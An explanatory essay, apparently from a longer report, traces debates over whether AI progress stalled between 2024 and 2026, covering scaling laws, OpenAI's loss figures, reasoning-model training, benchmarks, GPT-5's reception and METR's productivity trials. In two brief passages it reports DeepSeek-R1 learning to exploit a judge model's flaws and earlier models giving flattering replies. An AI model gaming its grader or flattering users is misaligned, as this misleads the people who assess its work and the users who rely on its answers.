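GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own tests. It answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. It scored 71.4% against 53.6% on graduate-level science questions, and 36.7% against 9.3% on a mathematics competition. But OpenAI already had o3-mini, a small and far cheaper reasoning model that scored 79.7% on the science questions and 87.3% on the mathematics competition, so a customer with a hard technical problem had little reason to pay for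 GPT-4.5.

Users had trouble seeing the difference. Karpathy, who had early access, said that OpenAI had used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute and that everything had become a little better in ways that were hard to point to. He posted five pairs of answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o on X without saying which was which, and voters preferred the older model in four of them. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5, though by only 57% to 43% on everyday questions and 63% to 37% on professional ones. Karpathy's poll covered only five prompts, mostly on matters of taste such as humour, and is much weaker evidence than the test of factual accuracy.

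On the ECI, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as The Information's anonymous sources had said. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 137.2, 11.4 points above GPT-4, and an early assistant based on GPT-3 at 104.6, 21 points below GPT-4. Epoch AI warns that scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The step in compute was also much smaller. GPT-4 took roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-3, which should cut loss by about 19% under the 2020 formula, compared with 11% for a tenfold rise. Employees who expected GPT-4.5 to repeat the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were expecting more than the scaling law implied.

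Bloomberg's comparison fits the index less well, because GPT-3.5 is only about 7 points below GPT-4. But Bloomberg's sources had seen Orion before OpenAI finished post-training it, and the released model also benefited from two years of better methods.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which Epoch AI scores at 137.4, at a small fraction of GPT-4.5's price for developers. It also announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July. OpenAI went back to a smaller pre-training run for its next main model. Epoch AI attributes the choice to time pressure, because competitors were ahead in coding, the public had expected a "GPT-5" since 2023, and post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long or used too much of the compute that OpenAI needed for experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says this retreat seemed to support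 the headlines that scaling was dead. It also gives the opposing case that the limits were temporary, partly because even the richest companies need time to build data centres.

### OpenAI's pre-training figures

Deciding between those two readings required knowing the loss of OpenAI's base models, which the company kept secret until 22 November 2026. That day its chief scientist published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use them to agree on common safety limits. Pachocki calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the scaling laws. OpenAI calculated it on code from its internal codebase that it had held out of training. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model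 that began to resolve open problems in mathematics. GPT-3.5 therefore typically gave the right next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the recent model about 47%.

The improvement was very uneven. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 0.08, more than three and a half years of decline at the slower rate, which leaves very little decline for the years between GPT-4 and the start of 2026.

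Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. The reports of November 2024 were therefore closer to the truth about OpenAI's base models than the company's public confidence suggested, but the conclusion that its systems had stopped improving was badly wrong. Data from other companies also suggest that the newer methods produced much of the improvement. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but by only 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length.

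GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat stretch. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so prediction improved when OpenAI trained a much larger model. OpenAI then returned to smaller base models that it could afford to post-train and serve. The GPT-4.5 result is evidence against the strong form of the pre-training claim, in which the scaling law has broken down. It isn't proof, because the law predicts the loss for a given amount of compute, and OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pre-training never plateaued and had merely become boring, but he too would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. When loss is plotted against time, a flat line may mean that larger runs had stopped helping or that OpenAI was not releasing larger runs, and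 the drop in loss in 2026 may reflect more compute, better methods or both.

The best explanation so far comes from a LessWrong comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. It argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. The timing fits a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. The comment relies on guesses about which model is which, and gw does not claim to be certain. OpenAI's own account is compatible with the argument. In a footnote cited in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. If gw is right, Orion's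 problems were real and took a long time to fix, but they were not a permanent limit.

Some people also doubt the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. If the first has a loss of 0.91 per token, the second has a loss of 1.01 and looks much worse. An uncorrected change could therefore hide real progress after GPT-4, but it could not explain the later fall unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz considers an artefact possible but unlikely.

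No one knows the lowest loss that a model could reach on this code either, a weakness that OpenAI's post acknowledges, as The Vanguard USA reports. If the lowest possible loss were 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.2, the fall would have removed only 21%.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve shows loss falling over time at Anthropic as well, so the long decline does not depend on one company's code or tokenizer. Kaplan cautions that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning.

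## September 2024 to mid-2025: reasoning models and a second way to use computing power

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion. o1 can catch a mistake or switch to another approach while it works through a problem. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 became more accurate with more reinforcement learning during training and with more time to think about each question. Both take a lot of computing power, but neither needs a larger base model.

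OpenAI did not explain in detail how it had trained o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a reasoning model with mathematics scores similar to o1's and published a description of how it had trained the model.

### How a reasoning model is trained

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a base model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They then repeated the following steps thousands of times:

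1. They gave the model a question whose answer a program could check, such as a math problem with a single numerical answer or a programming exercise with tests.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts, each consisting of some reasoning and a final answer. The attempts differed because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. A program scored every attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and the answer were in the required format. It did not judge the reasoning itself.
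4. The training algorithm compared each score with the average for the 16 attempts.
5. It adjusted the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

For the comparison, the algorithm calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts at an algebra problem reach the right answer, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring points for format). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the four correct attempts, including those in useless steps. This works because useless steps appear about as often in failed attempts, so their effects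 tend to cancel over many problems, while helpful steps appear more often in successful attempts.

If only one attempt in 16 had succeeded, its advantage would have been +3.87, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes most strongly. But if all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek made 10,400 of these updates, each using 32 questions, for about 5.3 million attempts in all. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew much longer. It began to check its work and explore alternatives, and in one attempt it wrote "Wait, wait" partway through, although DeepSeek had not yet trained it on examples of good reasoning. These habits may have predated this training, however. Guo and colleagues note that the pre-training data contained a lot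 of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

This first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released version, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected answers, about 800,000 of them according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). These extra stages made the model a much better assistant but barely changed its performance in mathematics, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 79.8% on AIME.

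The method needs answers that a program can check, which is difficult with an essay. For general requests DeepSeek used another model as the judge, but only in the last 400 steps of training, because with more steps R1 learned to exploit the judge's flaws. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, where each attempt takes a long time to test, and R1 was not much better at them than the company's ordinary model. So in January 2025 it was reasonable to ask whether the gains would extend beyond exam questions.

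### Accuracy and the logarithm of compute

OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute it used per question, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and the points rose roughly in a straight line. Over that range, then,

accuracy ≈ a + b × log10(compute)

where a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute adds b percentage points. If b were 10, a model that scored 50% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning would score 60% with 10,000 and 70% with 100,000. The second gain is as large as the first but takes ten times as many additional tokens. Inference compute therefore has diminishing returns too, much like pre-training, and the line must bend at some point because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

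Besides writing one longer chain, a model can write many chains and give the most common answer. If it reaches the right answer 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over dozens of different numbers, the right answer will usually be the most common. On AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% using the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o solved 9% or 12% (OpenAI gives both figures).

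Taking a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only to 13%. This is a good argument against Erik Hoel's comparison with a weak chess player who gets a week for each move. Extra attempts barely helped the older model, whereas training had changed what the newer model could do with the time.

Extra attempts are especially useful when something outside the model can check them. OpenAI entered a version of o1 further trained in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same conditions as the human contestants. With the permitted 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

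o1 was not better at everything. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people strongly preferred the preview version to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

### o3 and ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles on small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use. Language models had always done badly on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report from ARC Prize, which runs the test. When ARC Prize tested o1, it reported "only modest scores".

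In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its next reasoning model, o3. With six attempts at each puzzle, it solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles, at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts it solved 87.5%, at $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The second run halved the failures but used about 172 times as much compute as the first. That is a gain of roughly five percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

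The dollar figures are much less certain than the scores, because o3 had no price at the time. ARC Prize first put the cheaper mode at $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, a figure highlighted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that in spring 2025 ARC Prize raised its estimate for the expensive mode from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle. The figure of $4,560 dates from December 2025 and assumes o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. Only the assumed price changed between estimates, not the amount of computation.

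OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC Prize's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize could not say how much this had helped. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was also a different model. The Decoder reports that it scored 41% with low compute and 53% with medium, about 20 points better than o1 but far behind the preview. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored below 3%. The December scores therefore show what OpenAI could do with a great deal of compute, but overstate the performance of the model it released in April.

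ARC Prize called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" in handling unfamiliar tasks and said that nobody could have got these scores by putting more compute into GPT-4. "Further progress is about new ideas", it wrote. This supports Marcus's 2022 view that larger models of the same kind would not be enough. The rise in the best score from 5% to over 75% within a year is also strong evidence against a stall.

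### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models had a more basic limit. Questions from mathematics tests may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

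Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's ordinary model V3. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the hardest, every model scored zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

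Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. He showed that the test counted models as failing some puzzles that have no solution, such as River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped partway through a long list of moves, with a note that this was to avoid making it too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials for a firm result, and that most models failed before nine disks, although the token limit should have mattered only at about 12 or 13.

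Some of the collapse may come from small errors compounding over many moves, as in Sinha and colleagues' formula. A model that makes each move correctly 99.5% of the time and never repairs a mistake would finish the puzzle in 86% of attempts with 5 disks, 53% with 7, 28% with 8 and less than 1% with 10. A chart of these results would show a collapse even though the model was equally reliable on every move. Such a model would be unreliable at carrying out a thousand steps by hand, but there is no threshold at which its reasoning breaks down.

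This doesn't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues found. River Crossing with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four, though it could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so rarely appeared in the models' training data. If so, this is the weakness Marcus described in 2018, when he wrote that networks do badly on cases far from their training data. Lawsen's programs provide little evidence that models have overcome it, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise whose solution appears in many textbooks.

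However, the Apple paper is weak evidence that AI had stalled. It compares models from about the same date, but showing a stall would require finding that newer models collapse at the same point as older ones. The reasoning models in the paper got further than the ordinary ones before they failed.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues raised a question that matters more for the future of the method: whether the training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve.

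They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a single attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high k (the number of attempts allowed per problem) therefore reveals abilities that an ordinary test would miss.

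Training can raise one of these scores while lowering the other. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time, then after training solve the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average score on a single attempt would rise from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

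Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, one base model of 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of a set of science and mathematics problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

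DeepSeek's recipe suggests why this would happen. The model learns only from its own attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem that it fails to solve in all 16 tries. If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and slow progress in pre-training would eventually hold back reasoning models as well. But the trained models in their experiments were still far from that limit. Their single-attempt scores were more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts.

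Raising a model's success rate from one attempt in a hundred to nine in ten is often more useful than adding a new ability. Someone who gets 256 different answers to a hard question has to know which one is right. This may be easy if a program can check the answers, but someone who wants medical advice has no such program. The trained model is more capable in the usual sense of the word.

The later evidence is mixed. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models, giving the reasoning and ordinary versions the same number of tokens. The two did about equally well on an older set of mathematics problems, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME. This could mean that reasoning training helps on harder problems, or that the older questions had leaked into the training data. People scored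 higher on the 2025 competition than on the previous year's, while the models scored lower, which suggests a leak.

The title of a 2026 paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, contradicts Yue and colleagues. A curriculum orders problems by difficulty, which might help a model that fails all 16 attempts at a hard problem. The model could first learn from easier problems until it occasionally solves the hard one, which gives the training a success to reinforce. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result. They tested fairly small models with modest amounts of reinforcement learning, and they found that a small model did gain new abilities when it learned from the written reasoning of a stronger one. Their finding is good evidence about the methods of early 2025 but much weaker evidence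 of a permanent limit.

### Ord's argument about cost

Toby Ord accepts that reasoning models brought impressive gains, but thinks that further gains will require much more compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he analyzed OpenAI's published results and found that an improvement that takes 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore improves performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

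Companies could afford huge increases at first because they had spent so little on this kind of training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs of any kind, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. A 10,000-fold increase, or four tenfold steps, might take a year or two at the early pace but more than six years at the slower one. Ord concludes that most future gains from this method will have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time a model answers.

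That last point is central to his argument. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference each time someone asks a question. The multiples also can't be compared directly in dollars, since a company can spend a hundred million dollars on a training run but not on a single answer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *o1 a technical primer* noted that OpenAI's charts for training and inference probably cover very different amounts of compute.

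Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with Ord that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do sometimes. It disputes two of his other points. It argues that the price of a given level of performance falls quickly, so an answer that is very expensive now may soon be cheap. It also argues that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and that the training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference compute made possible before. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in their smaller models, so the two disputes are partly about the same unsettled question.

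The Centre for Future Generations suggested another reason why the expense might not last. A model that reasons for longer produces more correct answers. Developers can use those answers to train the next model, so some of the money spent on inference also pays for training.

Ord also suspects that the cost of AI agents is rising steeply as they take on longer tasks, a question he raises in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied by comparing the models' costs with human wages. It found that, for tasks of the length each new model could complete half the time, the model's cost as a fraction of the human cost had not increased. When it capped spending at 1/32 of what a person would cost, the length of task that models could complete grew almost as fast as without the cap. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger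 tasks use more compute"* explains that total spending can mislead because a ten-hour job uses more compute than a one-hour job, just as it takes more of an engineer's time. The higher total doesn't mean that the model has become more expensive relative to a person.

On that measure, o3's best score on ARC-AGI-1 was very poor value, at about 900 times the cost of a person. Redwood Research's figures suggest that this ratio was not typical of the tasks people want to use AI for. But they don't refute Ord's point about training, because costs can stay low relative to wages while each further improvement takes a larger multiple of compute. His argument gives reason to expect slower gains from reinforcement learning once spending on it has caught up. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) later built a similar expectation into a forecast.

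Meanwhile, reasoning models had already shown that AI systems could improve without further gains from pre-training, a distinction the headlines of November 2024 had missed. DeepSeek made its whole gain on AIME with the same base model and no further pre-training, in the same months that OpenAI was finding GPT-4.5 hard to justify at its price. A company could be disappointed by its latest pre-training run and still have a system far better at mathematics than any it had a year earlier.

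## August 2025: the reaction to GPT-5

Few people were using the reasoning models that were doing so well in mathematics. In the summer of 2025, 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used one on a given day, according to figures from Altman quoted in Willison (2025). Many of the others had stayed with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because it was ChatGPT's default. The next release they were likely to notice was GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August.

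### What OpenAI promised and what it released

Altman had raised expectations for GPT-5. In late 2024 he said that AGI might arrive in 2025, and in January he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). Shortly before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in Star Wars. Marcus, in *GPT-5*, quotes him comparing GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". But Altman had not promised that GPT-5 would be AGI. In the February post announcing GPT-4.5, he described GPT-5 as a system that would combine OpenAI's technologies, including o3.

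According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5 used a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for hard ones. A program called a router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation and on requests such as "think hard about this". In ChatGPT, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and several other models, and it was available even to free users.

OpenAI called GPT-5 "a significant leap in intelligence". It reported a score of 94.6% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose defects OpenAI later reported. When GPT-5 reasoned at length, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error, and it outperformed o3 while writing 50–80% fewer tokens. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and it ran the benchmarks at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper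 bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

### Why users were disappointed

Many users got much less than the upper bound. VentureBeat reports that the router was down for part of the first day, and that Altman admitted this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Even when the router worked, results varied. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, complained that asking "GPT-5" a question sometimes got you the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within one conversation. In the ranking behind his remark, which Willison mentions, GPT-5 came first with high reasoning effort but ranked below GPT-4.1 with minimal effort.

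The router introduced more people to reasoning models, and the share using them daily rose to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers. On any given day, though, 93% of free users still used only quick models, which had improved much more slowly than reasoning models since 2024. Most of the public therefore judged GPT-5 by comparing one quick model with another.

Other users were angry about losing GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT without notice. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring it back, according to *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (Newport), and OpenAI restored it for paying customers about a day after the launch. One user quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) had relied on it for "emotional nuance", roleplay and creative collaboration. Many found GPT-5 cold by comparison. This was partly deliberate,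 since OpenAI had cut the share of flattering replies from 14.5% to under 6% in tests it designed to provoke flattery, and acknowledged that such a cut can make users less satisfied. People had good reason to resent the sudden loss of a model they liked, but they were complaining about GPT-5's manner, and a model can easily become more capable while becoming less agreeable.

Within hours, people were also sharing mistakes. One map of the United States had states called "New Jefst" and "Krizona" and showed Nevada as an extension of California, according to *GPT-5 failed the hype test*. OpenAI's own launch included a chart in which lower scores had taller bars. Altman called it a "mega chart screwup", Notebookcheck reports. Marcus tried GPT-5 for about an hour, and it got several of his first questions right and failed only on images. Some defenders replied that GPT-5 still used an older model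 to draw them.

Mistakes like these refute the claim that GPT-5 was an expert in every subject. But earlier models made the same kinds of mistakes, so these don't show that GPT-5 failed to improve on them. Marcus granted that it hallucinated less often.

Marcus also cited the betting site Polymarket, where the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. However, that bet was about OpenAI's position relative to its competitors, which can worsen while every company's models improve. Developers seemed more enthusiastic. According to Futurism, Altman said that traffic on OpenAI's service for developers had doubled in 48 hours.

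### Newport's argument

On 12 August The New Yorker published the most careful case that the problem went beyond a bad product launch, Cal Newport's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* The line under the headline said GPT-5 was the latest product to suggest that progress on large language models "has stalled". Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been great leaps because OpenAI had scaled up pre-training, and that the companies turned to post-training when Orion disappointed. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up, since a mechanic can get more out of a Camry but can't turn it into a Ferrari. He accepted that GPT-5 wrote better code and that newer models wrote more naturally, but he thought these gains were narrow, like the improvements in a software update.

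Newport's history of pre-training was largely right. OpenAI's figures later showed that its base models had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But he described the scaling law as an aggressive curve resembling a hockey stick, when the curve that Kaplan and colleagues published bends the other way. He also wrote that GPT-3 was ten times larger than GPT-2, when it had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Both errors understate how much scaling the earlier leaps required, and so make the later disappointment look like a failure of the scaling law.

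The car metaphor assumes that post-training can change a model only so much, which is the point in dispute. DeepSeek's huge gain in mathematics had come from reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model, and it was larger than the metaphor would suggest. Yue and colleagues' finding that such training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable is better support for Newport, as is the fact that the largest gains had come in subjects where a program can check the answer.

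Marcus also cited two studies of reasoning, Apple's paper on puzzles and one from Arizona State University. The Arizona State researchers called step-by-step reasoning "a brittle mirage" that vanishes on problems unlike the training data. They worked mainly with small models that they had trained from scratch on artificial letter puzzles, though Marcus wrote that they had shown this "even in the latest, greatest models". Their setup gave them complete control over the training data, but it makes their paper weak evidence about GPT-5.

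Newport's forecast was milder than the line under the headline. He thought AI tools might make "steady but gradual advances" over the next few years, and that programming and academia would change dramatically but the job market as a whole might not. A reader could accept all of this without believing that AI had stopped improving.

### Marcus in The New York Times

Marcus reached a larger audience on 3 September with *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (2025). He called GPT-5 a step forward but said that it "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". He also cited xAI's Grok 4, which had a hundred times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better, and Meta's very large Llama 4, which was mostly a failure. He concluded that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. He wrote that governments and investors should support other methods, including systems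 with explicit models of the world and hybrids of neural networks with symbolic AI.

Marcus's conclusion does not follow from GPT-5, because OpenAI probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI also estimated. The results of a smaller run don't show what a larger one would have achieved. OpenAI's decision to use less compute is still some evidence for a weaker claim, that larger pre-training runs were poor value at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted this in a long reply to the essay, but said it was already clear after GPT-4.5.

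The comparison between the two Grok models is more relevant, since xAI did use far more compute. But under the 2020 formula, a hundredfold increase cuts loss by only about 21%, even if all of it goes into pre-training. Marcus's "moderately better" was an impression, and he gave no measurement showing that Grok 4 had fallen short of the predicted improvement.

Mowshowitz also thought Marcus had misled readers about the users who wanted their old model back, because Marcus didn't mention that they mostly missed its personality. He pointed out that Marcus, when pressed for a date, had put AGI about 8 to 15 years away. Mowshowitz considered that alarmingly soon, and few readers would have guessed it from Marcus's essay.

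### The change of mood

Others reached the same conclusion with less argument. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, said that every GPT up to the fourth had been a massive jump and that "four to five was not noticeably better". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, also quotes Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who said that the capacity of single models was "actually saturating" and that this was one reason to use a router. OpenAI, however, said it intended to merge the parts of GPT-5 into one model in the near future.

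By late August, Silicon Valley was talking much less about AGI. Altman called it "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had predicted in April that AGI was three to five years away, urged the industry to stop fixating on superhuman AI. White House officials soon cited GPT-5 as a reason to dismiss the idea that AGI was imminent.

Investors' worries added to the mood. Fortune (2025) listed GPT-5 alongside warnings that the share prices of the largest technology companies no longer reflected their earnings. It also reported a calculation that data centres had contributed as much to economic growth in the first half of 2025 as consumer spending. Newport quoted the technology analyst Ed Zitron, who estimated that seven large companies had spent $560 billion on AI over 18 months, with AI revenue of only about $35 billion. These figures may point to a bubble,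 but technology can advance rapidly during a bubble, as railways and the early internet did.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

A randomised trial by METR, published in July, a month before GPT-5, seemed to offer harder evidence. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that job. The group completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7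 Sonnet.

Fixing the list of jobs before the coin toss avoids a weakness of earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or completed tasks. AI can raise such counts without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues measured the change in working time instead:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

They estimated S at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. So a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. On the same scale, the programmers had predicted 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed AI had cut the time to 80. Economics experts had predicted 61 minutes, and machine learning experts 62.

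Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the unreliability of the AI's code. They warned that AI might well be useful in other settings, and that later models might speed up these same programmers. METR still expected some people to misread the surprising result, and in August it described how hard it had thought about presenting it in a way that wouldn't invite this (METR, 2025).

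The trial showed that people can be badly wrong about what AI does for them. This undermines enthusiastic testimonials, but it also undermines Marcus's remark, which Newport quoted, that he did not hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 models. The trial did not measure whether AI was still improving, since it compared work with and without AI over a single five-month period. To learn about progress, METR had to repeat the experiment with newer tools.

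METR (2026) began doing so in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. These are the estimated changes in working time in both trials:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
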